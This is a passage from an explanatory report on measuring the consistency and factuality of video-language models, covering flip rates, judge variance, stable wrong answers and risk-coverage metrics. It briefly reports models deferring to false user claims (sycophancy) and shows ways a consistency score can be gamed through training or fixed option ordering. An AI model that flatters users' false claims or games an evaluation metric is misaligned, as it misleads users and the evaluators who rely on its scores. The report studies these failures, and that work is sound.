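The standard version repeated itself on about 8% of the clips, so its three-point gap is based on few questions. The other version repeated itself on 61% of them and was nearly as accurate. A one-letter answer is too short to contain a loop, so a multiple-choice benchmark cannot detect this problem.

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, a setting that makes tokens the model has already used less likely to appear again. Cao and colleagues tested it on the video-only version at a temperature of 0.7:

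| Penalty | Repetition rate | CLIPScore | Accuracy from the description alone | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.2295 | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.2284 | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| 1.2 | 36% | 0.2261 | 61.2% | 79.8% |
| 1.3 | 10% | 0.2196 | 59.5% | 79.8% |

CLIPScore is an automatic measure of how well a text matches images. For the next column, a text-only model answered questions about the video using only the description. As the penalty rose, the descriptions became less repetitive, but both scores fell, so the descriptions also became less faithful to the video. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this loss. For one clip, the original description contained "in the black shirt" 13 times. With a penalty of 1.3, the repetition stopped, but the description mentioned groceries and a phone that were not in the video.

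When a description was repetitive, Cao and colleagues also asked again with altered frames. Across four alterations, this produced a non-repetitive description in 41% of cases. Two of the alterations, shuffling and reversing the frames, could make the model describe events in the wrong order, so a tester would need to check the new descriptions for accuracy before using this method.

A repetition score doesn't replace a comparison between runs. A model that falls into the same loop every time has perfect run-to-run stability.

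### Asking a model to confirm its own caption

*ARGUS* includes a test of whether a model's descriptions agree with its answers to questions. For 50 randomly chosen videos, the test gave a model the video and each sentence of its own caption, and asked whether the sentence was true or false. The judge had already labeled each sentence as factual or hallucinated, so the model's answers could be scored against those labels. In one example, a model described two chameleons in its caption but, when asked, correctly confirmed that the clip showed one.

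Across the 50 videos, the correlation between the model's accuracy on these true-or-false questions and its hallucination score was −0.48. *ARGUS* treats this moderate correlation as evidence that checking facts and describing a video are partly separate abilities. With 50 videos, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.67 to −0.23, so the strength of the correlation is quite uncertain.

The correlation is also hard to interpret because the questions come from the model's own caption. Suppose a model says "true" to everything it wrote without checking any of it. If 80% of its sentences about a video are factual, it gets 80% of the questions right, so its accuracy falls by exactly as much as its share of hallucinated sentences rises.

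A clearer measure of self-consistency is the share of a model's own sentences that it confirms, reported separately for true and false sentences. Rejecting either kind is inconsistent, but rejecting a true sentence introduces an error, while rejecting a false one means the model can spot its own mistake. The tester should mix in altered versions of the sentences so that always answering "true" doesn't earn a perfect score.

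*ARGUS* also had four models caption each video three times with the same prompt. The standard error of the average hallucination score was 1.63 points for InternVL2 and 2.86 for Qwen2.5-VL, which *ARGUS* describes as minimal. If these are standard errors over the three runs, single runs typically varied by about 2.8 and 5.0 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Using three other prompts made little difference to the averages. As with multiple choice, a steady average doesn't show that the captions of individual videos stayed the same.

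### Separating the judge's errors from the model's

All the methods that compare meaning rely on a judge, which can give different verdicts on the same text, and these errors add up quickly in long captions. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 3% of questions when it is given the same caption again. With 19 questions per caption, it would change at least one verdict on 44% of captions (1 − 0.97^19), even if the model had written the same text each time.

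The first safeguard is to have the judge read the same texts again and measure how often its verdicts change. This takes little extra work because it needs no new captions. *VCapsBench* queries its judge three times per caption and uses the consensus, which reduces random errors. Publishing how often the three verdicts differed would also show readers how large those errors were. Repetition matters even with a strong judge, because GPT-4o's repeated ratings of video quality matched in only 67% of cases.

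To measure the model's variation separately, a tester can collect several captions per video and have the judge score each one several times. Here is an example for one video, with scores out of 100:

| Caption | Judge's three scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 74, 72 | 72 | 4 |
| B | 60, 64, 62 | 62 | 4 |
| C | 81, 75, 78 | 78 | 9 |

The variance within each row comes from the judge and averages 5.7. The variance between the three averages is 65.3, which includes a third of the judge's variance because each average is based on three scores. Subtracting 5.7 / 3 leaves 63.4 for the model. The standard deviations are about 2.4 points for the judge and 8.0 for the model, so most of the variation in this example comes from the model. In practice, the tester would average the variances over many videos. If the judge also splits the captions into claims, it should split them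 again for each score, or the test will miss variation from that step.

Repeating the same judge cannot reveal a bias that affects every run, so the tester should also try a different judge. *VCapsBench* scored captions from ten models with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The accuracy rankings were almost identical, but the inconsistency rates changed a lot:

| Model that wrote the captions | Inconsistency rate, Gemini as judge | Inconsistency rate, GPT-4.1 as judge |
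|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6% (1st) | 10.3% (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% (3rd) | 10.2% (3rd) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.8% (6th) | 9.7% (1st) |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 17.5% (8th) | 10.1% (2nd) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 21.6% (10th) | 13.4% (10th) |

Gemini may favor its own captions, or the two judges may differ in when they call a question unanswerable. Either way, which model has the lowest inconsistency rate depends on the judge. Changing the judge mattered less in *ARGUS*, where GPT-4o's rankings of 23 models correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with those from four other judges. However, the models ranged from very weak to strong, which makes similar rankings easier to achieve.

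Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, and a judge can be very stable without being useful. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had several video-language models rate answers from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with those from a debate between text-only models that had the correct answers. Video-LLaVA gave almost every model an average close to 4. Its agreement with the debate ratings was near zero on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, while GPT-4o's was as high as 0.60 on some types of question. These figures don't measure agreement with people, and the judges are now old.

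Adding more judges did not help in that study. Giving GPT-4o the weaker judges' reviews lowered its agreement with the reference method, and selecting the better judges for each type of question did not raise agreement above that of GPT-4o alone. A tester who uses several judges should therefore compare each one's verdicts with people's on a sample of captions before combining them. The sample should include some captions on which the judges agree as well as some on which they disagree, since judges can make the same mistake.

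## When a stable answer is wrong

A video-language model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the extreme case, it ignores the video and picks whichever option sounds most plausible. Moving the sampling grid or adding frames never changes its answer, so its flip rate over frames is zero. Changing the option order may still detect this, since Qwen3-VL's answers flipped more often when Zhu and colleagues removed the video. But if the text makes one option seem much more likely than the others, the model can pass that test too.

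### When giving the same answer is the error

A tester can expose such a model by changing the video so that the right answer changes too. *VidLBEval* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 521 multiple-choice questions, pairing each original video with a similar video that has a different answer, and also with a copy distorted by random noise. Its score, biased visual consistency (BVC), counts the pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice and at least one of the two is wrong. A lower BVC is better.

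The published percentages only make sense if the denominator is the number of pairs with at least one mistake. VideoGPT+, for example, got both answers right on 421 of the 521 distorted pairs. It gave the same answer twice on 74 of the other 100, which makes its BVC 74.0%. The last column below shows the scores as shares of all pairs.

| Model | Both answers right | BVC, distorted video | Same answer with a mistake, share of all pairs |
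|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat | 17.3% | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| VideoChat2 | 26.9% | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| VideoLLaVA | 63.2% | 69.8% | 25.7% |
| VideoGPT+ | 80.8% | 74.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4V | 83.4% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

By BVC, VideoGPT+ looks far more biased than VideoChat. Yet it made this kind of mistake on slightly fewer questions. VideoChat failed most of the pairs, but usually with two different answers. BVC therefore describes the type of mistake a model tends to make, and a reader also needs to know how often it makes one. (All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table says little about current ones.)

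A repeated answer counts against the model only when the noise is strong enough to hide the evidence. If the cup is still visible through light noise, a good model should keep its answer. A tester can check whether the evidence is hidden by asking a few people to answer from the distorted clip, with "cannot tell" as one of the options.

### Five probes of whether the video matters

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, REVEAL, from situations where relying on the text or on common sense gives the wrong answer. They tested 11 models, although not every model on every probe.

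- **Video sycophancy.** The prompt confidently makes a false claim about the video, such as that someone poured milk out of a bowl rather than into it, and asks the model whether it agrees.
- **Language-only shortcuts.** The question is about the order of steps in a cooking video, but the video is black, unrelated or has its steps rearranged.
- **Temporal expectation bias.** The video runs backwards, has a piece missing or contains some other oddity, and the model has to notice.
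- **Cross-frame integration.** Black strips hide three-quarters of each frame. Four copies of the frame in a row each show a different quarter.
- **Camera motion.** The model has to say whether the camera panned, tilted or zoomed.

The table gives one result from each probe, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Probe | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a false claim | 89.6 | 78.9 | 29.9 |
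| Recognizing that a video is blank | 100 | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| Noticing shuffled frames, cuts and similar changes | 97.0 | 30.6 | 2.9 |
| Answering from partly hidden frames | 92 | 8 | 6 |
| Naming the camera motion | 98 | 20 | 15 |

The blank videos give the clearest example of a stable wrong answer. The right choice was that the video did not show enough to tell, but most models named a cooking step. Across the three kinds of altered video, 56% to 70% of the models' errors were the answer that the usual recipe would suggest, compared with about 33% for a model guessing among the three wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on longer blank videos. When asked for the first action, it was right 10.5% of the time with five seconds of black frames and 0.5% of the time with a minute.

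GPT-5-nano did much better on blank videos, at 56.3%. However, Sethuraman and colleagues reported 22.0% for the same model in an earlier version of the paper, on what appears to be the same test, so the 56.3% figure needs confirmation.

Scores on the sycophancy probe are harder to interpret because the right response is always to disagree. A model that disagrees with everything would get 100%, and one that answers at random would get 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.8% before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 29.1% after it. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that this training makes models defer to users. But the untuned model may simply have answered more randomly, which would move its score towards 50%. Adding an equal number of true claims to the probe would distinguish between the two explanations.

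When parts of the frames were hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8% if it could choose "cannot answer". Without that option, it fell from 80% to 40%, as Sethuraman and colleagues report in the earlier version. Many of the failures with the option were therefore probably refusals, and declining to answer from a mostly black video is not a hallucination. The open models also received only 64 frames. An evenly spaced sample that small will rarely include all four pieces of one original frame, so the test partly measures the effect of frame sampling.

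The two newest models in the study, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5-nano, are from 2025, so the best current models may do better. The probes are still useful because an ordinary consistency test could miss all these failures.

### Where the evidence gets lost

To find where Qwen2.5-VL loses the visual evidence, Sethuraman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to tell forward videos from reversed ones. It was right 73.1% of the time using the visual encoder's output, but only 53.0% of the time using values from near the end of the language model (chance is 50%). For camera motion, with four choices, accuracy was only 39.3% even at the encoder. They infer that the model encodes the direction of time but later overrides it, and that it barely encodes camera motion at all. However, the information could still be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot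 read.

Another experiment tested how much the video affects the model's reply when the prompt suggests an answer. They gave the model a real video, a black one and one made of random noise, and compared the probabilities of its first output token. The comparison used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) is the probability of token t with the real video and Q(t) its probability with the other one. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

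| Prompt | Real video against black | Real video against noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: what is happening in the video? | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| Leading: lists the steps of a recipe and asks which came last | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Replacing the video with noise hardly changed the probabilities under the leading prompt. According to the paper's abstract, several models produce nearly identical outputs for real videos and noise under assertive prompts. But according to its appendix, this analysis covered one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it seems to rest on a single real video.

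The two prompts also call for different kinds of reply. A description can begin in many ways, but a reply to a question with lettered options has only a few likely first tokens, so the divergence might have fallen even if the recipe had contained no hint of the answer. A better control would keep the lettered options and scramble the steps. The experiment does show how a model could pass every test that changes the frames, since even noise made almost no difference.

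### Reporting factuality with consistency

A factuality benchmark can show whether stable answers are true. *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) mentions two that cover different kinds of hallucination. VideoHallucer separates errors about visible content from unsupported additions, and VidHalluc focuses on contradictions about time.

They also built their own question set, Video Hallucination Diagnosis (VHD), to find mistakes that several models share. It has 801 two-option questions based on 341 clips. The evidence is clearly visible for 333 questions, and the key evidence is hidden for 290. The other 178 reverse an expected event, so common sense points to the wrong answer. Two people reviewed every candidate question and agreed on the correct option for 89.2% of those they both considered valid. A third person settled the disagreements.

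Ren and Chandra then compared the answers of three models from different families.

| Questions | All three models agree | All three agree and are wrong | Error rate when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence visible | 74.2% | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Video contradicts expectation | 65.2% | 55.6% | 85.3% |
| Key evidence hidden | 77.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% |

When the video contradicted common sense, agreement among the three models was a sign of error. Their accuracy on these questions ranged from 16.3% to 37.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been wrong on at most 44% of the questions, but the actual figure was 55.6%. They were also confident when wrong, with each model giving its wrong answers an average probability between 0.73 and 0.92. Raising the number of frames from eight to 16 changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

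Publishing a factuality score next to a flip rate is a good start, but it doesn't show whether the false answers are the stable ones. For that, a report has to divide the questions by both properties. Here is an invented example with 200 questions, each asked several times:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Unstable | 24 | 36 | 60 |
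| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The same table works for captions if a judge first groups claims with the same meaning and each row counts claims instead of questions. A false claim that appears in every caption counts as stable and wrong.

### How well instability warns of error

The table also shows that accepting only stable answers lowers the error rate from 38% (76 of 200) to 28.6% (40 of 140). Instability is a useful warning here, since 60% of the unstable answers are wrong. But the filter misses 40 of the 76 errors and discards 24 correct answers. Asking more times would not reveal those 40 errors if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

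Results for real models look similar. For the two Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues tested, 47.0% of answers were stable over ten option orders. Since 34.0% of answers earned credit under the all-correct rule, the remaining 13.0% were stable and wrong. (This assumes that the 3,000 results behind the 34.0% are those of the two Qwen models, which seems likely from the numbers.) Accepting only the stable answers would have cut the error rate from 44.0% to 27.7%, but it would have required ten passes per question and left more than half of the questions unanswered.

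A score that ranks answers from most to least trustworthy is more informative than a yes-or-no flag. One way to judge such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the score is meant to identify right answers, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

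Pairing each of the example's 124 right answers with each of its 76 wrong ones gives 9,424 pairs. If stable answers score 1 and unstable ones 0, the right answer scores higher in 100 × 36 = 3,600 pairs and the two tie in 4,864. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (3,600 + 4,864 / 2) / 9,424, or 0.64.

The margin between a model's two leading options is one such score. Zhu and colleagues found that it predicted whether an answer would flip when the options were reordered (AUROC 0.831) better than whether the answer was right (0.695). It also predicted flips in two models not used to develop the method, with AUROCs of 0.867 for InternVL2.5 and 0.876 for MiMo-VL.

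The margin predicts flips better than errors, which makes sense because a large margin means only that the model scores one option well above the others. That gap could come from the video itself or from what usually happens in such videos. On VHD's reversed events, relying on what usually happens leads to wrong answers with large margins.

### Risk and coverage

Someone who uses a model this way has to decide how many answers to accept. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Accepting only the stable answers in the example gives a coverage of 70% and a risk of 28.6%. With a finer score, one can accept answers one at a time, from most to least trusted, and plot the risk at each step to get a risk-coverage curve.

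The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all the steps:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_j (number of errors among the top j answers) / j

Suppose a score ranks five answers in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.20. The average would be 0.13 if the two wrong answers came last and 0.71 if they came first. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking cannot reach zero when some answers are wrong, because the last steps must include them.

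AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate r. For a large number of answers, the lowest possible value is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

With an error rate of 38%, the lowest possible area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is about 0.08. Because AURC depends partly on accuracy, it is better to use it to compare different scores for the same set of answers than to compare models with different accuracies.

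### Four views and three models

Ren and Chandra did exactly that. They tried to improve the ranking of answers that three models had already given, without changing any of the answers. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Each model saw each video in four ways:

1. an evenly spaced grid of 16 frames, which supplied the answer
2. eight frames from a grid moved by half a step
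3. a denser grid of 24 frames
4. eight frames in reverse order

The baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen option. The new score combined that confidence with how the probabilities changed across the four views and how much the other two models agreed.

A score that works on one benchmark can fail on another. An early version of the method, which used no correct answers from the new benchmark, improved the ranking on EgoSchema by 19.81% but on Video-MME-v2 by only 0.09%, and made one model's ranking worse. Ren and Chandra therefore added a check. They trained a simple statistical model on half the new benchmark's videos, with their correct answers, and used its score only if resampling whole videos showed a reliable improvement. Otherwise, they kept plain confidence. They had also trained a second score on the older benchmarks, but the check never selected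 it.

They tested the result on the other half of the videos from two benchmarks. HERBench has long videos and questions that need evidence from several moments, while Perception Test has short videos.

| Reduction in AURC | HERBench, 963 questions | Perception Test, 911 questions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 11.39% | 0% (kept plain confidence) |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.26% | 28.14% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 13.29% | 28.46% |
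| Average | 16.64% | 18.87% |

The 95% intervals for the averages are 12.12% to 22.61% and 15.43% to 22.14%. On Perception Test, the check rejected the new score for InternVL3.5, but using that score would have improved the model's ranking by only about 2%.

These percentages understate the improvement because no ranking can bring AURC to zero. Given the models' accuracies, perfect rankings would have an average AURC of about 0.17 on HERBench and 0.06 on Perception Test. The method lowered the average AURC from 0.339 to 0.281 on HERBench and from 0.149 to 0.116 on Perception Test, a little more than a third of the possible improvement in each case. For someone who accepts only the top-ranked half of the answers, the error rate fell from 37.3% to 30.8% on HERBench and from 14.8% to 8.3% on Perception Test.

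Most of the gain came from comparing different models. The next table shows how much AURC fell with different kinds of evidence, without the check. A negative number means the ranking was worse than ranking by confidence alone.

| Evidence | HERBench | Perception Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stability over the views, with no training | −15.15% | −36.09% |
| Four views by the same model, with training | 1.68% | 1.74% |
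| One view by each of three models, with training | 14.11% | 18.29% |
| Four views by each of three models, with training | 16.64% | 19.57% |

A model's confidence predicted its errors better than whether it kept the same answer across different views of the video. The reversed view may be one reason. If a question depends on the order of events, a model that follows the video should change its answer when the frames run backwards, but a simple count of agreement would penalize that change. A useful follow-up would leave out the reversed view.

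Agreement with other models is much more useful, and using it doesn't always require training. On HERBench, ranking answers by their average support from all models and views reduced AURC by 15.57%, a result statistically indistinguishable from the full method's. On Perception Test, the best training-free score reduced AURC by 11.67%, clearly less than the full method's 18.87%.

The averages also leave out some failures. On HERBench, the ranking improved for ten of the 12 kinds of question but became 18.60% worse for those about verifying and arranging scenes. The HERBench result comes from only 34 test videos. The larger risk is that models can all agree on the same wrong answer, as they did on VHD's reversed events. Anyone who relies on agreement between models should include such questions in the labeled sample.

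## Whether standard benchmarks should include consistency tests

Asking a question several times can expose unstable answers, but at present hardly anyone runs these extra tests and publishes the results. Paruchuri and colleagues checked the documentation that developers publish with their models and found none that reported a flip rate for reordered inputs. Scores in the same table can also come from models with very different frame limits. Brkic and colleagues list a maximum of 768 frames for Qwen2.5-VL and 50 for SmolVLM.

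A few benchmarks include consistency in their main score. MMBench does this by rotating the answer options, and Video-MME-v2 does it by grouping questions. The debate is about whether other benchmarks should add a consistency test, and what form it should take.

### Rankings and individual answers

A consistency test would be useful partly because unreported choices can affect comparisons between models. Moving the frame grid changed Qwen3-VL's lead over Qwen2.5-VL by 2.77 points, and one option order in ten reversed a ranking. Average scores already seem stable enough to compare models that are far apart, since none of the studies suggests that a different offset or option order could erase a ten-point lead. For models that are close, averaging the score over several orders and offsets addresses the problem more directly than reporting a flip rate.

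The better reason to include consistency tests is that a user gets one answer at a time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 30% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, so its users can't depend on it for any of them. It would succeed five times in a row on only about 17% of tasks (0.7⁵).

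This argument applies less directly to option order, because people rarely ask about a video by typing out four lettered options. In practice, order matters mainly when a developer gives the model a fixed list, such as the categories in a content-moderation tool. Users often change the wording, however, and trimming a clip changes which frames the model sees. Cutting five seconds from the start of an 80-second clip moves every frame in an eight-frame grid. A benchmark meant to predict what users will see should therefore give more weight to wording and frames, even though option order is the easiest to test.

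Users also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal unstable answers. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were in their answers to medical questions. The flip rates were 8.8 to 62.1 percentage points higher than the chance of error implied by the stated confidence. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the flip rate covers several orders while the confidence refers to one answer. If each answer departs from the usual one 10% of the time, the flip rate over six runs is 47%. A model that correctly stated 90% confidence would still show a gap of 37 points.

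### What evaluation guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

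The passages that Princeton University quotes from the draft give some support to consistency tests. The draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. It warns that prompt format can cause "random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis may not cover. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and it has a section on qualifying claims. Paruchuri and colleagues cite the draft as part of a wider call for evaluators to qualify the assumption that order doesn't matter.

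That is weaker than a requirement to test for consistency. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make reliability a design principle and repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft supports disclosing and checking irrelevant choices, but it does not require a flip rate.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every model's output in the same way, but says that how strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Using the same settings for every model suits a controlled comparison, whereas measuring the best a model can do may require settings chosen for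 that model. The same distinction applies to frame sampling.

### Whether stability simply follows capability

A separate consistency score may add little if the most accurate models are also the most stable. In Paruchuri and colleagues' audit of 18 models, the correlation between capability and flip rate was about −0.95, so someone who chose the most capable model would usually get one of the most stable.

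The correlation is less helpful for choosing among leading models, because their ranking on consistency depends on what the test changes. When the researchers reordered the answer options, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer on 9% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11%. When they reordered the documents from a search, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer on 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 8%.

Visual tasks also provide evidence that equally accurate models can differ in stability. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, based on a recording. They then reworded the task description and kept the recording the same. They counted a contradiction when a model gave a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. The table shows the results for rewordings that switched between describing an action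 and describing its goal.

| Model | Recordings with contradictory ratings | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.3% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.7% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1% | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.7% | 1.13 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B were almost equally accurate, but Gemini contradicted itself on many more recordings. The larger Gemma model contradicted itself more often than the smaller one. Jeung and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of several recordings. Among models with similar average error, the ones that contradicted themselves less made better choices.

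The results for this kind of rewording seem to come from only about 140 of the dataset's 834 recordings, since every published rate in this column is a multiple of 1/140. With a sample that small, the 12-point gap between Gemini and Qwen would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A model can also avoid contradictions by giving nearly every robot a low rating, so readers should look at the two columns together.

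The Princeton researchers found a similar pattern in agents. Across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability also includes how well an agent predicts its own failures, and they describe the findings as preliminary. Together, these studies suggest that a consistency score would help buyers choose between models of similar accuracy.

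### Changes that alter the right answer

A consistency test is unfair if its changes alter the correct answer. Reordering the options carries little risk of this once the tester has removed questions that refer to an option's position, but rewording is riskier. Two people reviewed 210 of Jeung and colleagues' candidate rewordings, and 25 were flagged by at least one reviewer as changing the meaning. If faults were that common and occurred at random, 47% of questions with five unchecked rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording.

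The researchers filtered the candidate rewordings with three language models and discarded any that even one model flagged. In the sample of 210, this removed 24 of the 25 faulty rewordings, along with 17 that the reviewers had accepted. Only one of the remaining 169 was faulty. At that rate, about 3% of questions with five rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording. Losing some good rewordings matters little because it is easy to write more.

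No filter of this kind exists for frames, so a person has to check whether each set of frames contains the evidence. If this takes too much work, a benchmark can still report how often answers change when the frames do, as long as it labels the figure "sensitivity to frame sampling" rather than the model's error rate.

A separate problem is that a wrong answer key can distort results. Princeton University reports that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark skewed the measurement of how well agents predict their own failures. Such errors can affect strict accuracy and group scores, but not flip rate or pairwise disagreement, which don't use the key.

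### The lack of evidence on leading models

Most of the evidence on video questions comes from small open models. Zhu and colleagues tested five, all with seven or eight billion parameters, and acknowledge this limit. Their 54% flip rate may not apply to the best models of late 2026. Paruchuri and colleagues and Jeung and colleagues found that commercial models were not perfectly consistent either, but neither study used ordinary questions about videos.

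This gap is a reason to run the test on leading models. Testing five models on 300 questions, with ten option orders and three offsets, would take 45,000 requests, the same number of passes as Zhu and colleagues' main test of option order. If a hosted service accepts a video file and picks the frames itself, the tester cannot set the offset directly and has to trim the clip or send the frames as separate images.

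### The cost of an audit

A full audit of Video-MME's 2,700 questions under ten option orders and three offsets would need 2,700 × 10 × 3 = 81,000 passes, 30 times as many as one ordinary run. The same audit on 300 questions needs 9,000, or about 3.3 times as many as an ordinary run. A third design, described at the end of this section, needs even fewer passes. It runs the whole benchmark once and then repeats 500 questions under four other conditions.

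| Design | Passes | Equivalent ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2,700 | 1 |
| All questions, ten orders, three offsets | 81,000 | 30 |
| 300 questions, ten orders, three offsets | 9,000 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary run plus four more passes on 500 questions | 4,700 | 1.7 |

Brkic and colleagues needed 5.2 hours to run Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Video-MME with up to 96 frames per video. At that speed, the four designs would take about 5 hours, 6.5 days, 17 hours and 9 hours. These times assume that their run covered all 2,700 questions. If it covered only 900, which would fit their published standard error, the times would triple. Saving the frames for each offset reduces the work, because the program then reads each video only three times for the 30 conditions.

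However, 300 questions are too few to compare similar models, and testing fewer conditions misses some unstable questions. On text questions, Paruchuri and colleagues found that testing two orders revealed between 47% and 80% of the flips found with six. Benchmark designers who need only an overall rate can accept missing some unstable questions and report pairwise disagreement.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is an open research question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations are good practice. For consistency tests, using a random subset of questions seems easy to defend, since the evaluator can publish the margin of error. The compute required is therefore a good reason not to audit every question under every condition, but a weak reason to skip consistency tests altogether.

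### When the score becomes a training target

Once a benchmark includes a consistency score, developers will try to raise it. Zhu and colleagues' attempt to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B for consistency shows how this can go wrong.

Three of their seven versions had a penalty for giving the options different probabilities when their order changed. A model can reduce such a penalty without becoming more consistent in which option it chooses. For example, a model might give four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10 in another. One such penalty, the average KL divergence of the two sets from their mean, is then 0.059. If training changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 in the first order, and 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 in the second, the penalty falls to 0.0001, but the model still chooses a different option in each order.

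Something similar happened with the strongest penalty. The median gap between the two leading options fell from 0.83 to 0.60, and the flip rate on 150 Video-MME questions rose from 53.3% to 80.0%. Three other versions were trained to repeat answers that the model already gave with high confidence. With a high confidence threshold, this training raised the flip rate by 10.7 points. The only reduction in the flip rate in the experiment was not statistically significant, and accuracy also fell.

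These failures show that training on a stand-in for consistency can make a model less consistent. Because measuring the flip rate revealed the failures, they aren't evidence that developers can game it.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, may work better. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies that report gains from rewarding consistent answers: *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). These gains do not necessarily conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who used a different method and trained only a small set of added weights. A reward that requires answers to be both correct and unchanged would also not reward the model for making its probabilities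 more equal.

Training on the task may also help. In Jeung and colleagues' study, a four-billion-parameter model trained specifically to rate robots contradicted itself on only 8.6% of recordings and was more accurate than every general-purpose model. However, its developers also built the dataset that the benchmark's recordings come from, so it may have had an advantage.

A developer could still easily game a flip rate by sorting the answer options alphabetically, so that the model always receives them in the same order. The flip rate under reordering would then fall to the re-run floor even though the model had not improved. A benchmark can make such tricks less useful by testing several kinds of change, keeping some of them secret, and including changes that should alter the answer.

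### Six forms of adoption

A benchmark can respond to inconsistency in several ways, some of which require no extra passes.

| Form | Extra work | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| State the sampler | One line of text | The choice still affects the score |
| Fix the sampler | Agreeing on one and sharing it | The shared choice is still arbitrary |
| Average over offsets | Two more passes per question with three grids | Many individual answers still change |
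| Release answers for each question | Publishing a file | One run alone cannot show instability |
| Add a consistency column | About 0.7 of an ordinary run with the cheapest design | Developers may train for the score |
| Combine consistency and accuracy | Several passes or related questions per item | Readers cannot tell which one lowered the score |

Zhu and colleagues recommend either stating the offset along with the number of frames or averaging over several offsets. They point out that fixing the offset would make a score easier to reproduce but no less arbitrary. Averaging has limits too, because some hosted models do not provide the option probabilities it needs, and averaging over every option order would take too many passes.

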